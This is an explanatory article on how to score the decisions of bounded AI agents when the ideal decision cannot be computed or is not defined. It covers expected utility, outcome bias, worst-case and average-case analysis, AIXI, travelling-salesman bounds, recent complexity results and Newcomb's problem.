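# Benchmarking bounded AI agents when ideal rationality is undefined or uncomputable

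## What it takes to score a decision

A benchmark of decision-making is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure how well an agent chooses among its options. The obvious rule, comparing the agent's decision with the best possible one, works only if someone knows what the best decision is. For many tasks nobody does, either because finding it would take more computation than anyone has or because "the best decision" has no definite meaning. Researchers then need another way to score the agent, and the candidates come from economics, psychology and computer science.

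### Agents, environments and expected utility

In the widest sense, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines an agent more narrowly, for current AI systems, as something with a goal, a memory, a set of available observations and actions, and a way to work out a course of action while it runs. A bare language model fails this definition because it keeps nothing after it answers. The same model qualifies when it runs in a loop where it observes, acts and remembers. The environment is the set of situations the agent meets, with their probabilities where known. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) defines a decision as an irrevocable allocation of a valuable resource.

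Suppose a software agent decides each morning whether to send a delivery van round the ring road or through the town streets. The ring road is quick unless there is a jam. Jams happen on one morning in five, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which ones.

| Route | No jam (80%) | Jam (20%) | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 20 min | 60 min | 28 min |
| Town streets | 32 min | 32 min | 32 min |

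Utility is a number for how good an outcome is from the decision-maker's point of view. If every minute matters equally, the utility of a trip can simply be minus its length in minutes. The expected utility of an action weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

Here a is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, u(o) is the utility of an outcome, and p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given action a. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) uses an integral instead of a sum, which also covers a continuous range of outcomes. For the ring road the sum is −(0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60) = −28, and for the town streets it is −32, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the ring road.

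The usual justification for this formula is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out its three conditions. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never run in a circle. Second, it treats no gamble as infinitely better than another. Third, mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order. An agent whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The ideal standard builds on this theorem and is the best possible decision by expected utility, however much computation it takes to find.

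The theorem doesn't specify the utility function, and the choice of function can change whether a decision counts as good. Suppose the customer cares only whether the parcel arrives within 45 minutes. The ring road succeeds 80% of the time and the town streets always do, so under this utility function the agent chose badly by taking the ring road. The same problem arises in testing language models. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) argues that these models can look irrational because evaluators measure them against a goal other than the one they were trained on, which was to predict the next piece of text.

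### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

Sending the van by the ring road was the right decision even on a morning when a jam made the trip take an hour. A rival agent that had no better information and chose the town streets that day made a worse decision, even though its parcel arrived 28 minutes sooner.

People have trouble judging a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave twenty students short descriptions of medical decisions to rate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of the people who have it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, even though the stated probabilities were the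 same and the instructions reminded them to rate the quality of the thinking. Over all the matched pairs of cases, a good outcome added 0.70 points. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the study with 692 online participants and also found that outcomes affected their ratings.

Outcomes do carry some information. Baron and Hershey accept them as evidence when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, because a bad result then makes it more likely that the decision-maker took a risk it could have foreseen. An evaluator who sees only an AI agent's actions is often in that position. Averaging over repeated decisions also helps, but slowly. Trip times on the ring road have a standard deviation of 16 minutes, so after 64 mornings the average still has a standard error of 2 minutes, which is half the gap between the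 two routes. Where the probabilities are known, it is cleaner to score each choice by its expected utility and ignore the outcome.

### Four choices behind every standard

Suppose the evaluator has run enough mornings to be sure that the agent averages 28 minutes. Whether that is good depends on the best average achievable. On these two roads, with this information, no agent could do better. In a town with a toll tunnel that always takes 12 minutes, the same average would be very poor.

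Computer scientists meet the same difficulty when they rank algorithms. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, uses the example of the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The length of a program's tour alone is little guide to how well the program did, so one divides it by the length of the shortest tour. A tour of 900 km scores 1.2 if the shortest is 750 km. But even a sensible measure may fail to rank two programs, because each usually does better on some inputs. Roughgarden gives the example of InsertionSort, which is faster than MergeSort on a list that is already in order but far slower on long lists in general.

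To call one program or agent better than another, we have to pick a standard, meaning a rule for judging from an agent's behaviour how well it decided. Picking a standard involves four choices, all of which affect the delivery agent's score: what to compare the result with, which situations to count, how to combine results from different situations, and which of the agent's limits to hold fixed.

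On the morning of the jam, the agent's van took 60 minutes. Someone who knew about the jam in advance would have taken 32, so the agent was 28 minutes slower by that comparison. Compared with the best choice given the information it had, it lost no time. It is also 4 minutes faster on average than a rival that always takes the town streets, regardless of what happened that day. Any of these alternatives can supply the reference score, which is the score a benchmark compares an agent's result with, whether or not it is the true optimum. Readers need to know which one a benchmark uses, because the same trip can be scored as 28 minutes worse or as no worse at all.

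Scoring a decision requires specifying how often each situation occurs. If a jam has probability p, the ring road takes 20 + 40p minutes on average, and the town streets become the better route once p passes 0.3. Researchers who took their test mornings from a month of roadworks, with a jam every other day, would find the ring road averaging 40 minutes and mark the agent down for a ring road habit that serves it well the rest of the year. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, considers averaging over a stated distribution well suited to applications with plenty of recent and representative data, but warns that the mathematics may be manageable only for very simple distributions, which may not be realistic.

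**Average or worst case.** The ring road takes 28 minutes on average, against 32 for the other route, but on its worst morning it takes 60 minutes, against 32. Facts about the roads don't determine which of these summaries to use. Roughgarden describes worst-case analysis as a modelling choice that summarises an algorithm's performance on all inputs of a given size by its worst performance on any of them. This is attractive because a good worst-case guarantee holds for every user, including those who don't know which inputs they will meet.

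Scoring by worst case is pessimistic and can favour the wrong procedure. The simplex method, a procedure from the 1940s for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, routinely handles problems with millions of variables. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed artificial problems on which its running time grows exponentially. The ellipsoid method has a far better worst-case guarantee but is much slower in practice, so ranking the two by worst case would pick the wrong one. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives another example, the problem of telling whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their nodes. Almost all pairs are easy, although no known method is fast on every pair. Scoring by average performance avoids this problem, but the average is only as good as the probabilities used to calculate it.

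**The limits to hold fixed.** Suppose the delivery agent now has pictures from traffic cameras on its machine. They show whether there is a jam, but the machine needs six minutes to work that out while the van waits. An agent that always knew the answer without waiting would take the ring road on clear mornings and the town streets on the others, for an average of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 32 = 22.4 minutes. The wait raises the average to 28.4 minutes, slightly worse than the 28 minutes the agent averages when it ignores the cameras. By the ideal standard, which puts no limit on computation, the agent should still lose marks for ignoring them, because its average is 5.6 minutes longer than the ideal. If the evaluator treats the machine's speed as fixed, the agent made the right choice. On a machine three times as fast, using the cameras would bring the average to 24.4 minutes, including the wait,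 and ignoring them would be a mistake by both standards.

Lieder and Griffiths likewise hold a person's mental resources fixed when working out the best strategy, and add that a large enough change in those resources may mean redoing the analysis. There might also be a quick, rough way to read the pictures. Horvitz pointed out that when delay reduces the value of an answer, an approximation can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even if its answer is certain to be less than optimal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi say that a fair comparison of people with machines has to allow for the constraints of both. Otherwise, a low score may reflect a poorly suited test rather than a lack of ability.

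For agents that run on language models, the scarce resource is often measured in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes text. A token is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training, and it increases when the model writes more tokens of reasoning before answering. Foster lists token limits, money, deadlines and risk among the forms an agent's budget can take, and suggests that evaluators may have to judge a decision by the information, time and resources the agent had at the time.

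### Bounded rationality and the standards that followed

That suggestion goes back to Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who also helped to found artificial intelligence. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed replacing the all-knowing chooser of economic theory with one whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. Simon later named this bounded rationality. Its best-known procedure is satisficing, in which the chooser sets an aspiration level, looks at options one after another, and takes the first that reaches it. Someone selling a house, for example, might settle on $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer at or above that price, without estimating what further waiting would bring. In chess, satisficing can greatly reduce the search, since Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a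 game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and found that a player who looks only for clearly won positions could get by with examining fewer than a hundred. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978) describes aspirations as rising where good options are plentiful and falling where they are scarce. In the same lecture, Simon says that decision-makers facing an intractable problem can look for the best answer for a simplified world or a good enough answer for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general.

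Two lines of research grew out of this work. One studies the resources that deciding uses. The other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, studies how well a way of deciding fits the environment where someone uses it. Each has produced a standard that can stand in for the ideal one. A third standard comes from computer scientists who study problems that require each choice before later inputs arrive.

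- **Resource rationality** means choosing the procedure with the highest expected result after subtracting the cost of computation. It is a close relative of bounded optimality, which means running the best program that the given machine can run.
- **Ecological rationality** is the degree to which a decision rule succeeds in the environment where the agent uses it.
- **The competitive ratio** is the largest factor, over all possible inputs, by which an agent's result falls short of what someone who knew the whole input in advance could have achieved.

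## Ideals that exist but cannot be computed in time

All three of these standards are substitutes for the ideal one, and how much a benchmark needs a substitute depends on what prevents the ideal decision from being computed in time. An ideal is uncomputable if no program can produce it, however long it runs. It is intractable if a program can produce it, but the time or memory required grows unmanageably as problems get larger. It is infeasible if the answer comes too late to act on. A faster machine may solve infeasibility, but it helps little with intractability and not at all with uncomputability.

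### AIXI, an ideal that no program produces

The delivery agent knew how often jams happen. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such probabilities, and needs some before it can calculate an expected utility. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed a prior (a set of probabilities to hold before seeing any data) that covers everything a computer could generate. Pick a programming language, and give each program p that is ℓ(p) bits long the weight 2^−ℓ(p). A ten-bit program then weighs 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit program about a millionth. The prior probability of a string of data x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

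M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

The sum leaves out any program that extends one already in it. Short programs can produce regular data, so the prior gives more weight to simple explanations without excluding complicated ones.

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined this prior with the maximisation of expected utility and named the resulting agent AIXI. At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. If m is the last step, AIXI's choice at step k is

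aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_eₖ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q)

Here q ranges over the programs that would respond to the actions a₁ … aₘ with the percepts e₁ … eₘ. Each q is a possible environment, and the last sum gives the total prior weight of the environments that fit a given history. The rest of the formula works back from the final step to the present one, averaging over possible percepts and assuming that AIXI takes the best action at each step. AIXI is the ideal standard for an agent that knows only that some program generates its environment, although the weights depend on the programming language.

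No program can carry out this calculation. Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs eventually print x, and a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may print x on the next step or may run forever without printing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. One can still run all the programs side by side and add each one's weight when it prints x. The running total approaches M(x), but no one ever knows how much weight is still to be added.

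Hutter also described a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l that use at most t units of time per step. This version is computable but intractable, because it needs on the order of t · 2^l units of time for each action. With l at only 100 bits, 2^l is about 10³⁰.

Benchmark designers rarely face AIXI's problem in full, because they built the test environment and know its probabilities. They need the best policy only for that environment, not for every environment a program could generate. In the van example, finding that policy took a few lines of arithmetic. AIXI's uncomputability rules out a universal standard for agents, but the ideal decision in a particular test may still be computable.

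### The travelling salesman and NP-hardness

The travelling salesman problem is computable, since a program can list every possible tour of the cities and keep the shortest. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 tours. Ten cities have 181,440, and twenty have about 6 × 10¹⁶, which would take nearly two years to check at a billion tours a second. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says the best exact methods take roughly 2^n steps, or about a million for twenty cities. But every added city doubles the work, and a hundred cities would need about 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

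Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve. NP is the class where a fast algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes". "Is there a tour of at most 750 km?" belongs to NP, because a fast algorithm can add up the legs of a proposed tour. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes tens of thousands of problems that either all have fast algorithms or all lack them. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that none of these problems has a fast algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

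In the travelling salesman problem, an agent can show that its tour is 750 km long by submitting it. But nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no tour is shorter, so an agent might submit the best possible tour without the evaluator being able to tell.

### Chess under a clock

Chess has a finite number of positions, so one could in principle work backwards from finished games and label every position a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. The obstacle is the time this would take. NP-hardness doesn't apply, because it concerns how the required computation grows with problem size, and a chessboard always has 64 squares. A program that examines ten million positions a second and has five minutes for forty moves can examine 75 million positions per move. It would need three billion years to examine the 10²⁴ continuations that Simon estimated for eight moves by each side.

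The evaluator, though, may have months to compute what the player must work out during the game. Chess programmers have used that kind of time to build tables that give the result of perfect play for positions with seven or fewer pieces. A player without the tables can't work out those results in the seconds it has left, but an evaluator with them can mark its moves exactly. An ideal that the agent can't compute in time can therefore still be a good reference score. Whether the agent should lose marks for falling short of it is a separate question, which also came up with the slow traffic cameras.

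### Putting limits on an unknown optimum

Evaluators can often judge an agent's result without knowing the optimum. Suppose an agent returns a tour of length 105, and the evaluator can prove that no tour of the map is shorter than 100. The shortest tour is then between 100 and 105, so the agent's tour is at most 5% too long. If a second agent returns a tour of length 112 for the same map, its tour is between 6.7% and 12% too long, because the first agent has shown that 105 is achievable. Comparing the two lengths is enough to show that the first agent did better on this map.

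Lower bounds like this can be quick to compute. Removing one leg from any tour leaves all the cities connected, so the tour must be at least as long as the shortest network of roads that connects them. A computer can find that network quickly even for thousands of cities. But when a tour is much longer than the bound, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent did badly or the bound is loose. If the evaluator could prove only that no tour is shorter than 70, the tour of length 105 might be 50% too long or might be the best there is.

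The same network also gives a fast algorithm whose tours are guaranteed in advance to be at most twice as long as the shortest tour. The guarantee holds if the map obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct road between two cities is never longer than a detour through a third. Driving along each of the network's roads once in each direction visits every city and returns to the start. This trip is twice the network's length, which is at most twice the length of the shortest tour. The algorithm then skips any city already visited, which cannot lengthen the trip because of the triangle inequality.

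This factor of 2 is the algorithm's approximation ratio, the guaranteed factor between a fast algorithm's result and the optimum when the whole input is known. *Constant-Factor Approximations for the Biased Traveling Salesman Problem and Its Path Variant* (2026) gives the best known ratio under the triangle inequality as just below 3/2. Without the triangle inequality, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed ratio unless P = NP.

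When the aim is to make something as large as possible, the ratio is a fraction below 1. The standard example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm that guarantees about 0.878 of the maximum.

1. Give each node an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions. A link whose two arrows are at an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, and the algorithm chooses the arrows to make the total score U as large as possible. There are fast methods for this.
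2. Any division into two groups is a special case, in which one group's arrows all point one way and the other's point the opposite way. Links between the groups then score 1 and the others score 0. So U is at least as large as the best cut.
3. Slice the space at random through the centre, and put the nodes on each side of the slice into a group. The slice separates two linked nodes with probability θ/π, which is never less than about 0.878 times that link's score.

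On average, then, the algorithm cuts at least 0.878 U links, which is at least 0.878 of the maximum. U can also be used to score other agents. If U is 1,000 and an agent cuts 930 links, the agent has achieved at least 93% of the maximum on that network, even if the maximum is unknown. Sometimes U can prove that a division is optimal. In a network of three nodes that all link to one another, the best arrows are 120° apart and U is 2.25. The number of links cut must be whole, so no division can cut more than two, and separating any one node from the others cuts exactly two.

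### What changed in 2026

Claims that an ideal cannot be computed in time usually depend on an unproved assumption, and several of these assumptions changed status within weeks in October 2026.

One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so as to satisfy a list of clauses, each of which asks for at least one of three settings. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Under the ETH, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted this with an algorithm whose running time, as Fortnow reports it, is 2 to a power of order

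n · log log n / √(log n)

for n variables, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. Anthropic then released a refutation of its own. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks to zero eventually, which is all that a refutation requires, but it does so very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 when n is 65,536 and is still 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴, even before counting the constant hidden in "of order".

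The constants make the problem much worse. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated that even after improvements, and for formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones only once a formula has about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, says that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

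The refutation brings no speed-up for the travelling salesman problem, even in theory. Fortnow explains that translating the problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) shows how this happens for other problems whose solutions, like a tour, have to be connected. The natural way to write connectedness as a formula takes about n log n variables. Replacing n with n log n in the new bound makes the exponent larger than n, which eliminates the speed-up.

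Researchers had also used the ETH to prove lower bounds on the time needed to solve many other problems. Those results have lost their premise, but their conclusions may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them hold almost unchanged under an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. For finding the shortest tour through n points on a flat map, the ETH ruled out any algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √n. The older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49, or any other power of n below one half. A claim that finding the optimum takes exponential time, assuming the ETH, now needs a different assumption and perhaps a slightly weaker conclusion, but a claim that no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP needs no change.

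By contrast, OpenAI's model proved Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns systems of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b, in arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number. As the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz states it in a talk abstract in Aaronson's *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (2026), even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies 1%. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, as a result, it is NP-hard for a whole range of optimisation problems to do even slightly better than methods like the one with the arrows.

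For Max-Cut, this closes a gap left by earlier hardness results. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) records that the best of these made it NP-hard to guarantee more than 16/17 of the maximum, or about 0.941. That left open the possibility of a fast algorithm with a guarantee of 0.9, which would now imply P = NP. OpenAI's release also contains a direct proof for Max-Cut that bypasses the conjecture, according to messages from Moshkovitz that Aaronson quotes. The claim that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 0.878 used to depend on a conjecture that many experts doubted, and it now depends only on P ≠ NP. The claim still concerns guarantees that hold for every network. On a given network an agent may well cut 99% of the maximum, so a benchmark that gave full marks for 0.878 would be too lenient.

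P versus NP itself remains open. OpenAI released the Unique Games proof on 6 October with hundreds of other results, and Fortnow (2026) says in *Open No More* that none of them brings P versus NP closer to being settled. But that month's results also showed that widely believed assumptions can be false. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, counts four hardness assumptions he had favoured, of which three were false and one was true. One of the false assumptions was that finding the shortest route between every pair of n places takes about n³ steps. Anthropic's method takes n^2.9995, which saves less than 1% for a million places, even if the constant factors are equally good.

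### Hard problems with easy instances

The best answers to the tasks in a benchmark can be known even if the underlying problem is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but those need not be the inputs that an agent meets. In 2006, William Cook and colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. A search taking 2^n steps could not have finished, but their program used lower bounds to rule out nearly all the possible tours without checking each one.

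Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that current tools can often solve, or approximate well, practical instances of satisfiability and travelling salesman problems, and that NP-completeness is now a reason to try other approaches rather than give up. In his December 2026 post, he adds that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P might differ from NP while solvers still handle every problem people care about. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he also expects that no version of the algorithm that refuted the ETH will ever beat the standard method in practical 3-SAT solvers.

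The best solvers still fail on some practical formulas, and cryptographers deliberately construct hard instances. A benchmark designer who wants to challenge strong agents also has reason to choose hard instances, and may choose ones that the reference solver cannot solve either. Even if typical delivery rounds are easy to solve, a test set chosen for its difficulty may not be.

The way to find out is to run a good solver on the benchmark's own tasks and publish its best tours and the lower bounds it proves. Suppose it finds the shortest tour for 180 of 200 maps, and for the other 20 leaves a gap of at most 2% between its best tour and its lower bound. We then know an agent's average excess length to within about 0.2 percentage points, even though the problem is NP-hard.

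## Decisions for which no ideal is defined

Upper and lower bounds help with the travelling salesman problem because every map has a shortest tour, even if nobody has found it. Other decisions have no well-defined optimum to bound, and faster computers don't change that. The ideal may depend on an arbitrary choice of prior, or on which theory of rational choice the evaluator favours. In other cases, the definition of the ideal contradicts itself, or there is always a better option than the one chosen.

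### Priors that can make any policy ideal

AIXI is ideal only relative to a programming language, which sets the weights of the possible environments. The language matters little for prediction alone, because switching languages changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such bound holds for AIXI.

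A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. For any policy that a program can carry out, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct a trap, an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. They choose a language that gives the trap most of the weight, say 99%. An agent that follows the policy never finds evidence against the trap, because the trap and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations until the agent departs. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected value of departing is at most 0.01, so AIXI keeps to the policy as long as the policy's expected value is higher. For example, if the task is to predict a string of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the policy gets every third bit right, AIXI earns 1/3 on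 average, while guessing at random would earn 1/2.

Another language makes every policy ideal for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Each program in this language is preceded by m extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All actions have the same consequences when averaged over every setting of those bits, so AIXI ranks them all equally.

This matters for measurement because Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had turned AIXI's ideal into a score for other agents in 2007. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy π is

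Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

where ν ranges over all computable environments, w(ν) is the weight of an environment, and V(π, ν) is the reward that the policy can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the score and AIXI use the same weights. But suppose we give 99.9% of the weight to an environment that pays 0 for ever if the agent starts with the action AIXI would have taken under the old weights, and 1 for ever if it starts with any other. The old AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that any policy a program can carry out, including one that does nothing, comes as close as we like to the top score under some choice of weights.

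Pareto optimality needs no weights, but it can't distinguish between policies because every policy has it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but the same is true of any policy A. Suppose some policy B did at least as well as A in every environment and better in at least one. Then A and B must choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one A chooses, and 0 forever otherwise. A program can produce this "buddy environment" because it needs to store only a finite history and one action. A does better than B there, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any class of environments that includes these buddy environments.

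These languages are contrived, as Leike and Hutter agree, but nobody has found a principled way to say which languages are natural. Requiring a short translator between the chosen language and a reference language only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference language. The requirement can also still admit contrived languages. With the threshold at 0.01, the language behind the trap needs only seven extra bits to run programs written in the ordinary language, and if the policy is simple, the translator in the other direction can be short too.

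One notion of optimality remains viable in the survey. It requires the agent's average shortfall from the best policy to shrink to zero in the long run, whatever the environment. AIXI fails this requirement, but BayesExp, an agent that explores more, meets it. Oddly, an agent can also meet it by mistakenly entering a part of the environment that has no exit and gives almost no reward, because even the best policy would earn almost nothing from there. BayesExp also has to try actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous.

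A benchmark with a short list of tasks avoids the uncomputability but still needs weights to combine its scores. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 on a coding task and 0.3 on a planning task, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, A wins by 0.60 to 0.55. If planning counts three times as much as coding, B wins by 0.575 to 0.45. When the agent will face a known mix of tasks, that mix determines the weights, but a claim about general ability has no such mix to rely on.

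### An offer that no perfect chooser can accept or refuse

An ideal can be undefined even when everyone agrees on the rules and the payoffs. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) illustrate this in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* with a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A computer program chooses between two options. Option a₀ pays 0.5. Option a₁ pays 1 if the program, when run on this very problem, chooses a₀, and 0 otherwise.

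Suppose the program is deterministic and always chooses the more valuable option. Suppose also that it is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical and mathematical truth, including what its own code will output.

| The program's output | Value of a₀ | Value of a₁ | More valuable option |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0.5 | 1 | a₁ |
| a₁ | 0.5 | 0 | a₀ |

If the program outputs a₀, it knows that a₁ is worth 1, so it must output a₁ instead. If it outputs a₁, it knows that a₁ is worth 0, so it must output a₀ instead. Both cases are contradictory, and there are no others, so no program can meet the ideal standard, however long it runs.

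Scoring a program by what it earns usually agrees with scoring it by how far it falls short of the best alternative, but the two methods disagree on this offer. A program that takes a₀ earns 0.5 when a₁ was worth 1, and a program that takes a₁ earns 0 when a₀ was worth 0.5. Both fall 0.5 short, so an evaluator who compares each choice with the best alternative has to give them the same mark, even though the first program earns 0.5 more every time.

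An evaluator could easily build this offer for a software agent, although Oesterheld and colleagues call it extreme and unrealistic. The evaluator would run a copy of the agent, note its choice and set the payoff of a₁ accordingly. The agent can protect itself by flipping a fair coin that the copy does not share. Option a₁ is then worth 0.5 on average, the same as a₀, so neither choice is a mistake. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise like this in practice, but they object to a theory of rational choice that breaks down whenever randomness is unavailable. Evaluators can make it unavailable in a benchmark, for example by fixing the random seed so that others can repeat the test.

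### Newcomb's problem as a test question

Newcomb's problem, a milder form of the same difficulty, has divided philosophers since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that it knows holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The agent also knows that a predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

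*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts two lines of reasoning, described by Nozick, that both look valid but conflict. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Agents who take only the opaque box average $990,000, and agents who take both average $11,000. Evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about what is in the box, therefore recommends one-boxing, and would do so even if the predictor were right only 51% of the time. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can bring about. It recommends two-boxing because the money is already in the box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents the dilemma as a clash between maximising expected utility and the principle of dominance, under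 which an agent should take an option that is better whatever the state of the world.

Comparing winnings does not settle the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends two-boxing, grants that nearly all one-boxers end up with a million dollars and most two-boxers with $1,000. He still considers the one-boxers irrational, since each of them could have had $1,000 more. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), who favour the other side, accept in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that no theory of choice can come out richest in every situation, because someone could always set up a problem that pays agents just for using a rival theory.

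A benchmark's scoring rule can favour one choice here even if nobody intended it to. If the predictor is perfect, the one-boxer gets $1,000,000, which is $1,000 less than the two boxes held, and the two-boxer gets $1,000, which is all they held. A score based on earnings therefore favours one-boxing, while a score based on the shortfall from the best option favours two-boxing. Oesterheld and colleagues work through a variant with rewards between 0 and 1, in which an agent that always makes the choice analogous to one-boxing earns 0.75 and falls 0.25 short, while an agent that never makes it earns 0.25 and has no shortfall.

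Oesterheld and Conitzer tried to break the deadlock with a problem in which an agent that follows causal decision theory loses money it could have kept. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer picks therefore contains money with probability 25%, and buying it loses 25 cents on average. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more of containing money. A causal decision theorist concludes that such a box is worth at least $1.50 and buys it.

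Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this devastating for orthodox causal decision theory, but they also describe a way to avoid the problem. The buyer can use several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the most pessimistic one. Such a buyer keeps the dollar and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory has problems too. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential agent would take both once it had seen inside them, so it would pay in advance to commit itself to one-boxing. The dispute remains open, so a benchmark has no agreed answer to score agents against.

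Some questions about Newcomb's problem have right answers, such as how much an agent receives for taking both boxes if the predictor foresaw that choice ($1,000), and which choice causal decision theory recommends (taking both boxes). An evaluator can grade the answers to such questions as a test of capability, and separately record which boxes the agent itself would take as a fact about its attitude.

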